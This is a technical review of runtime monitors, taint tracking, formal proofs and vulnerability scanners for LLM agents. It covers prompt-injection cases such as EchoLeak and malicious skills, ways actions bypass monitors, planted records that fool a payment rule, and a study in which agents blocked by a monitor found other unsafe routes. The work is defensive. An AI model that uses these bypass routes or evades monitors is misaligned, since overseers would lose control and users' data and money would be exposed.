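An ordered list of calls still doesn't show which data may have gone into which message. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, FORGE, records this in a graph that links each message, tool call and result to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Under their version of the state machine's rule, FORGE blocks an action that sends information outside if the action depends, directly or indirectly, on both untrusted input and sensitive data.

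In a single conversation, this rule gives much the same results as the state machine, because the model receives the whole history at every turn and FORGE assumes that any of it could have influenced the reply. The graph becomes useful when several agents work at once. If one agent has read the supplier's email and another has read the accounts, FORGE can let both write to outsiders until a message between them links the email and the accounts.

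A rule like this would still block the invoice reply. Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote narrower rules that check whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether the action's destination came from an acceptable source. They compared these provenance rules with FIDES's rules on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. In all four configurations below, the program also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, itself a simple defense.

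| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| A filter that picks the allowed tools from the request | 73.4% | 3.1% | Not given |
| FORGE with FIDES's rules | 33.2% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 62.5% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |

The provenance rules stopped nearly as many attacks as FIDES's rules, and the agent completed almost twice as many tasks under them. The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, because AgentDojo's built-in agent lacks the hidden variables that help FIDES complete tasks under its own rules. Even under the provenance rules, the agent failed to complete a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The tool filter may be the better choice for a company that can tolerate a few successful attacks, but because a model picks the tools, the company can only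 estimate how often attacks will succeed, not guarantee that the filter will stop them.

Checking a rule takes very little time. In a separate customer service test with 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision time was under a millisecond. Some of the extra seconds in the table probably come from the additional turns a model takes after a refusal.

Those turns aren't always wasted. FORGE explains each refusal to the agent, and in the customer service test, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks. The gains were largest on tasks where FORGE had refused at least one action.

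*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one with a much worse outcome than FORGE's. That study's monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions on τ-bench, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. The difference could come from the models, the rules or FORGE's explanations. The review gives the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main findings, so it would be unwise to expect either result from a new application.

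### Labels that stay with the data

Checking tool calls with a monitor requires knowing what each call does. This is a reasonable requirement for a tool that sends a message, but many coding agents have a tool that runs any shell command, and one short command can start a program that reads files and contacts a server. Sistla and colleagues designed Tether for these agents.

Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, which collects any changes without touching the real files. It monitors the command's requests to the operating system and holds back network traffic. It then uses these observations to identify which of 11 kinds of action took place, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits all of the actions, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic; otherwise, it discards both.

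Tether also keeps a label on every file and on the agent's context. A copy takes on the label of the original, and when the agent reads a file, the agent's context takes on the stricter of its current label and the file's. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a confidential inventory over it and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the report file is now labeled confidential. It would also block the second upload if the agent had passed the inventory through ten temporary files.

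Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. They compared Tether with the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a language model reviews each command before it runs.

| Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

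Auto mode had fewer false refusals than Tether when it had the same policy, but it missed about one attack in nine. In particular, it didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts, whose contents the command line doesn't show.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 percent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other require a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether a permitted edit to a source file is malicious. They also used benchmark runs to refine the policy, so neither the 344 nor the 4.7 percent measures how Tether would do on unfamiliar tasks. The system tracing slowed their experiments, but they don't report by how much.

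When attacks are rare, a false refusal rate of 4.7 percent can also mean that most of the tasks Tether blocks are ordinary ones. If an agent is given a thousand tasks and ten of them involve an attack, Tether would block all ten attacks and about 47 ordinary tasks, a precision of about 18 percent.

### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote and tested five general rules. Each rule requires earlier approval for one class of risky action: deleting data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. They used an existing monitor, MonPoly, to check recorded agent runs against the rules. The runs came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks that combine innocent-looking tool calls into a harmful sequence.

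The rules flagged 71.8 percent of the STAC attacks and 70.1 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3 percent of AgentDojo's benign runs (36 of 123). If ten runs in a thousand contained an attack, the rules would produce about 7 real warnings and 290 false ones, a precision of roughly 2 percent. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of benign runs, because a banking agent's normal work involves moving money.

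Much of this comes from the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve anything the agent does later. Every risky action therefore breaks the rules, and a list of suspicious tool names would have given the same verdicts, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. In STAC, the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 cases. In τ-bench, by contrast, the agent is supposed to ask before it changes anything, and 52.5 percent of the recorded runs contain an approval before the change. The rules might be far more precise there, but τ-bench has no labeled attacks to test them on.

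Rules that used the data in the recordings did better. One flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account's records. Replacing a general payment rule with this one reduced the share of benign banking runs flagged from 44 to 24 percent, while detection fell only from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. The false-alarm rates come from just 25 benign runs with GPT-4o, but across all the models in AgentDojo's recordings, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

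Attackers can use such a record to deceive the monitor, because they write part of it. When the researchers planted a line that looked like a genuine account entry for the attacker, the payee rule stopped flagging 94 percent of the transfers it had caught. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only if it appeared in the result of a lookup that the agent itself had made. The planted line no longer worked, and neither detection nor the number of false alarms changed. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

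The weak and strengthened payee rules gave identical results on recordings of ordinary runs. A reviewer who tested only on such recordings, and not against an attacker who knows the rules, would have no reason to prefer the safer version.

The recordings also don't include times, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules such as "consent expires after 24 hours". A replay stops being realistic at the first refusal, because the recorded agent carries on as if the call had succeeded, while a live agent might give up, ask the user or look for another way to do the task. The 29.3 percent is therefore the share of runs with a warning, and the share of tasks that would fail could be higher or lower.

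### What a proof of the monitor covers

MonPoly and three other monitors flagged the same 347 STAC attacks and missed the same 136, because the final actions in those 136 fell outside the five classes that the rules cover. One of the other three, VeriMon, has a machine-checked proof that it applies its rules correctly, but the proof doesn't show that the rules cover every attack.

Tether's proofs go further by covering a particular policy as well as the monitor. Sistla and colleagues wrote the 24-rule policy in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, and proved seven properties of it. One is that if the agent's context contains no secret data when a run starts, data labeled "secret" never enters that context. Another is that once the agent has read sensitive or untrusted data, every attempt to gain administrator rights fails.

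These proofs use induction. If a property holds at the start, and no action that the policy allows can break it, then it holds after any number of actions. A model can write endlessly many commands, but the proof only has to cover Tether's 11 kinds of action.

The proof therefore depends on Tether sorting each command into the right kinds, and the code that does this has not been proven correct. When the researchers had another AI agent attack an early version, 40 percent of its attempts succeeded because the tracing had gaps. For example, it did not cover one way to give a file a second name. The researchers fixed the gaps, and two versions later none of the attempts succeeded. That result comes from only ten attack tasks, so it is much weaker evidence than the proof.

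FORGE's guarantees also require the monitor to intercept every action and receive accurate facts about events, identities and dependencies. Agent-C adds the assumption that no other process changes the data its tools use. That assumption could easily fail for the office assistant, since a colleague may record a payment in the accounts after the check but before the message is sent.

The policy's author must still label data correctly and write strong enough rules. If someone labels the accounts database "public", the monitor lets the balances out, even though a proof about data labeled "secret" remains valid. A rule can also be too weak. In the shop, an agent can identify a customer by email address, so a stranger who knows the address would satisfy a rule that requires nothing more. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux, took the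 security community around five years to develop.

Language models can help write policies, but the results vary. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues had more success using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write Agent-C rules from the shop's policy document. An agent under those rules scored the same on ordinary retail tasks as one under handwritten rules, but Kamath and colleagues didn't repeat the attacks with the generated rules. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement.

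Proofs have traditionally taken a lot of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now do part of this work, and Sistla and colleagues had one write the proofs about Tether's policy.

A language model can safely write a proof, because a separate program checks it and rejects any mistake. People still have to read the statement it proves, since the checker doesn't verify that this is the statement they needed. For instance, a proof that a parser can't crash on short inputs wouldn't cover long ones.

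Easier proofs would help secure LLM-integrated applications, because the components that most need a proof are ordinary, fixed code. A proof about a monitor or a tool-call parser covers every reply that any model could generate, up to any length limit the proof sets. For the office assistant, the parser would be a sensible place to start, because a flaw like the one in vLLM's parser could let an attacker run code before the monitor receives a call to check.

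## What runtime checks do not see

A policy monitor can't block an action that never reaches it, such as a payment reminder that the office assistant sends through a separate function instead of the message tool.

Such a function violates *complete mediation*, which Saltzer and Schroeder state in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The requirement covers startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder are also skeptical of designs that save time by remembering an earlier decision. If the assistant stores an employee's approval of a supplier's address, something has to cancel that approval when the supplier leaves the contact list.

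In Claude Code's auto mode, file operations already allowed inside the working folder skip the language model's review, according to *Shall We Approve?* (2026). The checks can also depend on how someone starts the program. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that, as of November 12, interactive sessions start in auto mode by default, while sessions that another program starts through Anthropic's Agent SDK start in manual mode. In those SDK sessions, a project's MCP servers load without an approval prompt, which a reviewer who tested only interactive sessions could easily miss.

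### Measuring which actions reach the check

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool server or a background process that keeps running after the tool that started it has finished. It then shows which of these paths a check would cover at each of several positions, from a gateway in front of the tools to the operating system's kernel.

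The tool guardscope tests whether actions on a running system bypass a runtime check. It first issues an action that the check must refuse, to make sure the check is working. It then replays 15 fixed actions, without a language model, while a separate sensor records what happens in the kernel. Comparing the two records shows whether each action was checked, bypassed the check, or was stopped by something else, such as a network block.

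Toyoda and colleagues ran the actions mainly through an agent program called Pi. The controls included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as a gateway, Pi's own permission checks, and ActPlane, which works in the kernel.

| Position of the check | Paths covered in theory | Test actions checked | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 of 15 | Remote tool calls only | The contents of the call |
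| Gateway for all tool servers | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 | The contents of the call |
| Inside the agent program (Pi's permission checks) | 5 of 15 | 7 of 15 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Kernel | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

Pi and the gateway for all servers checked the same seven actions, all of which were tool calls. The other eight actions wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials without going through a tool call. Putting a gateway in front of Pi's checks gave those checks more information about some calls but didn't cover any more actions.

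ActPlane checked seven other actions. It missed all the tool calls, because its kernel sensors didn't cover them, and one network message, because of a documented gap in its coverage. Together, a check inside the agent program and one in the kernel could therefore have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues didn't test the combination. Kernel controls can also be awkward to install. ActPlane failed to load on two of the kernel versions the researchers tried.

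The researchers chose the actions, which cover only four of the 15 paths, so seven out of 15 isn't an estimate of how much of a real agent's activity gets checked. The results for the other 11 paths come from analysis. An agent with three narrow tools also has fewer ways around its monitor than a coding agent that can run any command. "Checked" means only that the action reached the control, which may still have made the wrong decision.

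Judging from the documentation, Toyoda and colleagues conclude that AgentSpec, Progent, FORGE, CaMeL and FIDES, all described earlier, run inside the agent program. A check there doesn't cover a background process that keeps running, a job that the agent hands to a scheduler, or a request that a tool server sends back to the agent.

### From typed calls to shell commands

A monitor can check a call to the office assistant's message tool by comparing the recipient field with the contact list. But a shell command is a single string, from which the monitor has to work out which files the command will read and where it will send them.

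*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) describes a project that requires tests before anyone commits code. An agent can break this rule by running a script it wrote earlier that contains the commit command. A check on tool calls would miss the commit if it examined only the command that starts the script.

The command that runs may also differ from the one the monitor approved. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) describes five stages between the model's call and the program that receives it, including the shell's interpretation of the text. Each stage can change the command, so the monitor can miss changes made after the stage it checks.

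A check in the operating system shows what a command does but less about why. A kernel event may include a file's path but not the tool call or session that caused it. Tether, which traces commands this way, has to assume that a program that reads one file and writes another may have copied data between them. Sistla and colleagues found that 17 of Tether's 74 false refusals involved reads of sensitive files. Some came from broad searches that opened every file, whether or not the agent used the contents.

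Even a clear written rule can be hard to turn into a check. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents and found 1,361 rules. About 83 percent concerned something a computer could observe, but only about a quarter of those specified the exact commands, files or patterns. For example, the rule "Run the full test suite" doesn't specify which command to use.

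ActPlane therefore has an agent translate the rules into a form the kernel can enforce. A working agent can add restrictions for itself but can't loosen those loaded before it started. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, rules an agent generated beforehand prevented 74 percent of the unsafe behavior that occurred without ActPlane. The kernel applies the rules reliably, but the agent that writes them can still leave something out.

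### Permitted calls that exceed the task

A monitor can receive every call and interpret each one correctly, yet still let the agent go beyond what the user asked for. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find free meeting times in a calendar. The assistant, which also has permission to search email and send messages, reads the calendar, searches email for context, infers that there is a conflict and messages someone to reschedule. Every call is permitted, but the user asked only for free times. The paper calls this *authorization drift*.

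Their guard, RAC, begins each session with a *grant* that records what the user authorized, including the data, actions and purpose. Let *B* be the authority that a new call inherits from the earlier call it builds on. RAC refuses the new call if it goes beyond *B*. Otherwise, the authority passed on to later calls is

*B*′ = *B* ∩ *C*

where *C* is what the tool's settings allow to follow this call. Authority can therefore shrink or stay the same, but never grow. RAC also requires any data a call refers to to be covered by the grant or by an earlier result that the guard has verified. An email claiming that the user approved something adds no authority.

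Zhang and colleagues tested RAC on 1,008 sequences of calls that it should block, and it blocked them all. The best simpler method, which combined a list of allowed tools with a record of data already used, missed 509. But the researchers built the sequences around the rules that RAC enforces, so the perfect score mainly shows that RAC follows its specification.

A second test used plans from a language model that had no information about RAC. The guard blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden calls it reached (92.8 percent), compared with 163 of 237 (68.8 percent) for the best simpler method. Most of the 16 misses involved earlier notes or results whose trust status was incomplete in the recordings. These misses are worrying because RAC is supposed to refuse a call when evidence is missing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to the way they converted the plans for replay.

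RAC assumes complete mediation and, like Progent, can't correct starting permissions that are too broad. The prototype also refuses any call that draws on two separate earlier results, so it might block a reply that uses both the supplier's email and the accounts.

Attack tests can also miss excess permission. If the model ignores a hostile email, it never proposes the attacker's call, and nobody learns whether the monitor would have allowed it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests defenses on calls the agent never made. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to update a rent payment. *Ajar* also tests whether the defense would let the agent redirect a different payment to an attacker, or check a balance that the task doesn't need.

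The resulting score is the share of unneeded calls that the defense would allow, weighted by harm. An unneeded read counts as 1, and an irreversible payment counts as 27. Sharma and colleagues tested five defenses, including Progent, CaMeL and Claude Code's auto mode. Two of them had scores less than 0.009 apart on a scale of 0 to 1, but the share of ordinary tasks they let the agent complete differed by 37 percentage points. The slightly stricter defense let the agent complete more tasks, so a low completion rate doesn't necessarily mean tighter permissions.

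### Detectors and written instructions

A detector can run at the same point as a policy monitor, but its answers are estimates, so a reviewer needs its error rates on the kind of data it will receive. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions at its strictest setting. Fourteen of those errors came from a classifier that was trained on the text of prompt injections and mistook ordinary actions, such as sending email, for attacks.

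At the default setting, the actions most prone to these errors skip the classifier and go to another evaluator. The system then blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions, but with so few trials the true false-positive rate could be nearly 6 percent. Detection rates measured on fixed attacks probably also overstate how well a detector will do against attackers who adapt to it, especially since monitors based on language models are susceptible to prompt injection, as Sistla and colleagues warn.

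Written instructions to the model are weaker still, because nothing stops the action if the model ignores them. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word file of rules for coding agents alongside a gate that blocked forbidden requests. With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules and two with them, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. Without the gate, and with a neutral file instead of the rules, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs.

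The experiment can't show whether the rules themselves prevented anything at the three network boundaries, because a script error left the gate on there both in the runs with the rules and in the runs with no file. One agent, Codex CLI, passed 67.7 percent of hidden tests with the rules, down from 99.0 percent without them. It had followed a general rule in the file that conflicted with the tasks.

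#### Warnings in tool descriptions

Instructions can also go in an MCP tool's description, which the model reads when choosing a tool. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 servers and found security guidance in only 7 percent of the descriptions. Their system, SpellSmith, adds a warning about what the tool can do, which arguments might carry an attacker's text and when to refuse. It then has the model reconsider each call before making it.

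The researchers wrote 792 attack prompts based on known flaws in MCP servers and tested them on GPT-4o. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded in at least one attempt.

| Tool description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 63.9% | 3.2% |
| General warning | 28.4% | 1.5% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 9.1% | 0.1% |

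In the best result, one prompt out of 792 succeeded, or 0.1 percent. But most of the improvement came from reconsidering, and a warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as SpellSmith's own warning. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model more cautious in general.

Shi and colleagues' failure to test legitimate requests is therefore a serious omission. A model that refused every call would score a perfect 0 percent. They also used only one model, from 2024, and their results don't include the evaluation against adversarial attacks that they announced in the introduction. The 792 prompts are variations on 53 known flaws, so they aren't independent trials.

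Shi and colleagues present SpellSmith as an alternative to changing the server's code. They are right that code fixes are difficult. The average fix they studied changed about 204 lines, and 4 of 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable. But a new description leaves the flaw in the server, where a single bad call can still trigger it. SpellSmith seems better suited as a stopgap, which could be useful because the unfixed flaws in their collection had been public for an average of 92 days.

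### What to ask about the logs

When a check misses an action, the log may be the only way to discover it. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether reliable records of a breach could replace prevention, but noted that a clever attacker can undo records stored inside the computer. The office assistant's log should therefore be stored where the assistant can't change it.

A reviewer should first check whether the log contains the full prompt the model received, including tool descriptions and fetched emails, because the template in the source code won't show what misled the model. Full prompts and tool results can contain customers' data and passwords, so the log needs its own access controls. In one of Dhuri's runs, an agent listed its settings and printed four companies' API keys.

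The log should also record where data came from. For each accepted call, RAC stores the session, the earlier call it builds on, and its verified inputs and outputs, and links them with a cryptographic hash. A reviewer could use such a record to trace a wrong balance in a message back to the email or query that supplied it.

The log needs to record each tool's arguments exactly as the tool received them, along with the result. Without the result, an investigator might know that the monitor allowed a message but not whether the assistant sent it. *Metis* (2026) describes a system that pairs every accepted tool call with a final result, even after an error, cancellation or restart. For a shell command, the log should also include the files and network addresses the command actually used.

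A control should record each decision, whether "allow" or "refuse", with the rule and policy version behind it. A record of a refusal doesn't prove that the action was stopped. Toyoda and colleagues treat a control's records as claims and confirm a refusal only if the kernel sensor finds no sign of the action.

Finally, the reviewer should find out whether an alert would arrive before the action takes effect. Tether holds back network traffic and file changes until it reaches a decision, so they can still be stopped. A sensor that only observes can't report an action until it has begun. That may be soon enough if the action deletes a file that has a backup, but if a stranger has already read a balance, the company can't undo the disclosure.

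## The same vulnerabilities seen by different methods

A reviewer with limited time could best choose among methods by seeing how they perform on the same flaws. Researchers have published a few such tests, but two seem to contradict each other. In one, the fuzzer AgentFuzz found more than three times as many flaws as LLMSmith, an older static analyzer. In the other, AgentFuzz found fewer than half as many.

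LLMSmith, published in 2024, searches a program for chains of function calls that lead from a function users can reach to a dangerous one. It reports each chain and can then try ready-made prompts to test whether it is a real vulnerability. Searching for call chains is less precise than taint analysis, because a chain can exist even if none of the user's text passes through it.

### AgentFuzz against LLMSmith

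AgentFuzz, developed by Liu and colleagues, found 34 flaws in 20 agents and raised no false alarms. When they ran LLMSmith on the same agents, it found 10 of those flaws and raised 332 false alarms.

LLMSmith missed 25 of the 35 flaws that Liu and colleagues knew of. In 16 cases, the dangerous function wasn't one of the three that LLMSmith looks for. In the other nine, the program chose which function to call at runtime, so LLMSmith couldn't trace the chain of calls. Among the flaws that involve its three functions, LLMSmith found 10 of 19.

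Many of the false alarms were chains that ended in a value no user could influence. Others arose because LLMSmith links functions by name, which can connect the wrong ones, or because it did not detect checks in the code. The 332 also seem to include chains on which LLMSmith's ready-made prompts would have failed. If so, Liu and colleagues compared LLMSmith's untested candidates with AgentFuzz's tested ones.

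### TaintP2X against both

He and colleagues tested TaintP2X, their static analyzer that starts from the model's reply, on a different set of 35 known flaws. They took 17 from the earlier work on LLMSmith and AgentFuzz and the other 18 from Huntr and public vulnerability databases. TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7.

These totals count a flaw as missed even when a tool couldn't analyze the program or didn't support that type of flaw. He and colleagues mark such cases with a dash in their results. The table below leaves these cases out of each tool's score.

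| Type of flaw | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz | TaintP2X | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 17 of 22 | 3 of 4 | 18 of 22 | 21 of 22 |
| Database queries | Not analyzed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Reading or writing files | Not analyzed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Network requests to an attacker's choice of address | Not analyzed | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| All | 17 of 22 | 7 of 12 | 27 of 35 | 31 of 35 |

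AgentFuzz could analyze only 12 of the 35 cases, and it found 7 of those 12. Most of the cases it could not analyze were in libraries such as LangChain, which developers use to build applications. AgentFuzz works by sending requests to a finished application, so it cannot test a library on its own.

TaintP2X found 10 of the same 12 vulnerabilities, and the two tools together found all of them. AgentFuzz found a code flaw in AutoGPT and a query flaw in Vanna that TaintP2X missed. TaintP2X found five flaws that AgentFuzz missed, but four of those involved files, and AgentFuzz's list of dangerous functions doesn't cover file access. He et al. marked LLMSmith's results for the same four flaws with a dash. If these four are also excluded when comparing AgentFuzz and TaintP2X, AgentFuzz found 7 of 8 and TaintP2X found 6 of 8.

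TaintP2X's lead over LLMSmith also comes mostly from the types of flaw it covers. It found ten more flaws, nine of them of types that LLMSmith doesn't look for. The two tools found almost the same number of code flaws.

The tests don't really conflict, because Liu and colleagues used finished web applications that AgentFuzz could run, while He and colleagues used mostly libraries that it couldn't. A reviewer of the office assistant, which is a finished application, would learn more from the 12 shared cases than from the totals.

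He and colleagues' test also didn't count false alarms, so a tool that flagged every dangerous function would have scored well.

#### The four flaws that no tool found

The four remaining cases are a code flaw in LiteLLM (CVE-2024-6825), query flaws in LangChain (CVE-2024-8309) and LlamaIndex (CVE-2024-23751), and a LangChain flaw involving network requests (CVE-2023-32786). All four are in libraries that AgentFuzz couldn't run, but this doesn't explain much, because the static tools found 19 of the 23 flaws that AgentFuzz couldn't analyze.

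More importantly, three of the four aren't code flaws, so LLMSmith didn't analyze them either, and only TaintP2X could have found them. The LiteLLM flaw is the only one that two tools analyzed and missed. There are too few cases to conclude that these methods can't find some kinds of flaw.

### A test with installed skills

An attacker's text can also get in through a *skill*, a package of instructions, code and other files that a user installs to help an agent do a particular kind of task. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustProbe, a newer tool that looks for ways a malicious skill could misuse an agent's powers.

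TrustProbe combines static analysis with fuzzing. It finds paths in the code that lead to dangerous functions, then has a language model write a skill with a harmless marker to target each path. TrustProbe reports a flaw only if the marker reaches the function and the intended effect happens, such as a change to a test file. Across 11 open-source agents, static analysis found 1,566 paths, and TrustProbe confirmed 104 flaws.

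Four of the agents are written in Python, the only language that LLMSmith and AgentFuzz support. TrustProbe had found 20 flaws in those four. LLMSmith found 5 of them and raised 328 false alarms, and AgentFuzz found none after about 2,425 attempts over 57 hours. TrustProbe's score of 20 out of 20 is uninformative because the comparison counted only the flaws it had found.

AgentFuzz found none of these flaws, but that is weak evidence about how well it does the job it was built for. It sends requests as a user would, and these flaws were in what an agent does with an installed skill. When Wang and colleagues sent the skills' text as ordinary requests, attacks on only 7 of the 20 flaws still worked. Requests might be able to exploit more of them, because TrustProbe had written and revised the text to work as a skill. AgentFuzz had earlier found four flaws in older versions of two of the same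 agents.

LLMSmith's false alarms should be interpreted with similar caution. In this test, a report was correct only if a skill could control what reached the dangerous function, so a flaw that an attacker could exploit through an ordinary request, but not through a skill, would have counted as a false alarm. The researchers also checked only a sample of some of the reports.

Still, two separate teams found that LLMSmith raised more than thirty false alarms for each real flaw. That result is more convincing than any of the rankings, because in all three tests the winning tool's developers chose the flaws and the scoring rules. A fairer test would use flaws that none of the developers had chosen and would count both misses and false alarms.

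### General-purpose scanners

Many teams will start with a scanner they already have. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that established static analyzers found only 14 to 25 percent of the flaws in a benchmark of agent software. On Agent Audit's benchmark, where Semgrep found 10 of 42 flaws, Zhang and colleagues report that Bandit, a scanner for Python, found 29.7 percent. (The Bandit figure seems to be based on 37 flaws instead of the full 42, because the counts given are 11 found and 26 missed.)

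Semgrep and Bandit raised no false alarms on that benchmark, so their warnings are worth reading, but a scan without warnings is much less informative. The scanners' engines may be adequate despite the flaws they missed, because *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* adds rules for agents to existing analyzers without changing the analyzers. A team may therefore get more from adding rules than from switching scanners.

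### What each method costs

Static analysis takes much less computing time. AgentFlow, the analyzer that Wang and colleagues built to map agents and their tools, took a median of about 14 seconds per project. AgentFuzz averaged almost three and a half hours of processor time per application, and its developers had to connect it to each agent by hand. The two tools were tested on different programs and computers, but that can't explain such a large gap.

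It therefore makes sense to use static analysis to choose targets and fuzzing to test them, as AgentFlow's developers recommend and TrustProbe already does. In TrustProbe, fuzzing confirmed flaws in only 6.6 percent of the paths that static analysis flagged. The rest aren't necessarily safe, since TrustProbe spent at most eight rounds of revision or 15 minutes on each group of paths.

### Disclosed flaws and how people found them

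The tests above show what tools can find when researchers run them on chosen programs. The histories of individual flaws show what happened before anyone knew there was a flaw to look for. People found several of the best-known flaws by hand.

#### LangChain's math component

LangChain's arithmetic component ran code that a language model had written (CVE-2023-29374). Users warned about this in the project's public issue tracker before the flaw received its CVE in 2023.

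Only a prompt that asked for arithmetic was meant to keep the code harmless. Both LLMSmith and TaintP2X found the flaw when He and colleagues ran them on the old version, so static analysis could have caught it. But the flaw was well known by then, and tool developers could use it as an example when deciding what to look for. AgentFuzz couldn't run the library, but a fuzzer might have found the flaw in an application that used it.

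Someone reviewing the architecture could also have caught it by asking why a calculator needs to run arbitrary code. Liu and colleagues recommend replacing such code with a function that evaluates only mathematical expressions.

#### Vanna's charts

Vanna is a library that answers questions about a database and can draw a chart of the results. Charts were on by default. A model wrote the code for the chart, and Vanna ran it without a sandbox (CVE-2024-5565). Researchers at JFrog, a software security company, found that a question could make the model write other code. Instructions to the model again failed to prevent this.

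In He and colleagues' test, all three tools found this flaw. Both static analysis and fuzzing can find it easily because the model's reply goes straight to a function that runs code. But a reviewer could easily overlook it when writing a threat model, because drawing a chart sounds harmless.

The test set also includes CVE-2024-5826, which appears to describe the same mistake in Vanna. All three tools got credit for both entries. Two entries out of 35 make little difference to TaintP2X's score, but they account for two of AgentFuzz's seven successes.

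#### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security manually found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Instructions in the email could get Copilot to put private data into a web address in its reply. The application then sent the data out by automatically loading content from that address.

Several safeguards failed together. A prompt injection detector missed the email, an external link filter missed the address, and a rule limiting which sites the page could contact still left a way to send data out. Each safeguard may have looked reasonable when its developers tested it separately.

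No published test shows that an automated tool would have found EchoLeak. Static analysis with access to Copilot's code could, in principle, treat the display of a reply as a sink and trace the email to it. A fuzzer would need an oracle that detects outgoing requests while the reply is on screen. A policy monitor that checks only tool calls would have missed the leak, because displaying a reply isn't a tool call.

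Labeling data, as FIDES does, seems the most promising defense. The reply depended on both an untrusted email and private data, so a rule based on such labels could have stopped the application from loading outside content when it displayed the reply. But the rule would have to cover how replies are displayed as well as the tools.

A similar flaw appeared in Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports that crafted content in a workspace could cause sensitive data to leak after a user opened the workspace and sent the agent a message.

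#### Two guards that were too weak

TaintP2X found two flaws in programs whose developers had already tried to protect them. The coding agent gpt-engineer was supposed to edit files only in its working folder. It checked the start of each file path, but did so before working out where the path led. He et al. showed that a request could make it create a file outside that folder.

The other flaw was in AnyNode, a component for the image-generation program ComfyUI that runs code written by a model. AnyNode blocked a list of dangerous functions, but the list was incomplete, and the researchers again created a file they shouldn't have been able to.

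A scanner that lowers its confidence whenever it detects a check might have dismissed both paths. TaintP2X uses a language model to judge whether the check works, which seems to have helped here. Fuzzing could also have found the flaws if its oracle detected new files outside the permitted folder. Running either program in a sandbox would have limited the damage even if nobody had found its flaw.

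#### A skill that chose the command

TrustProbe found its example in the personal assistant OpenClaw in September 2026. A user asked OpenClaw to use an installed skill and follow its instructions. One field of the skill contained a command, which OpenClaw ran. In the test, the command only wrote a harmless marker.

OpenClaw's prompt tells the model to read and follow a matching skill, so the model was doing what the developers asked. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the user agreed to by installing the skill. Someone who installs a skill for formatting reports probably doesn't expect its author to be able to run any command on their computer.

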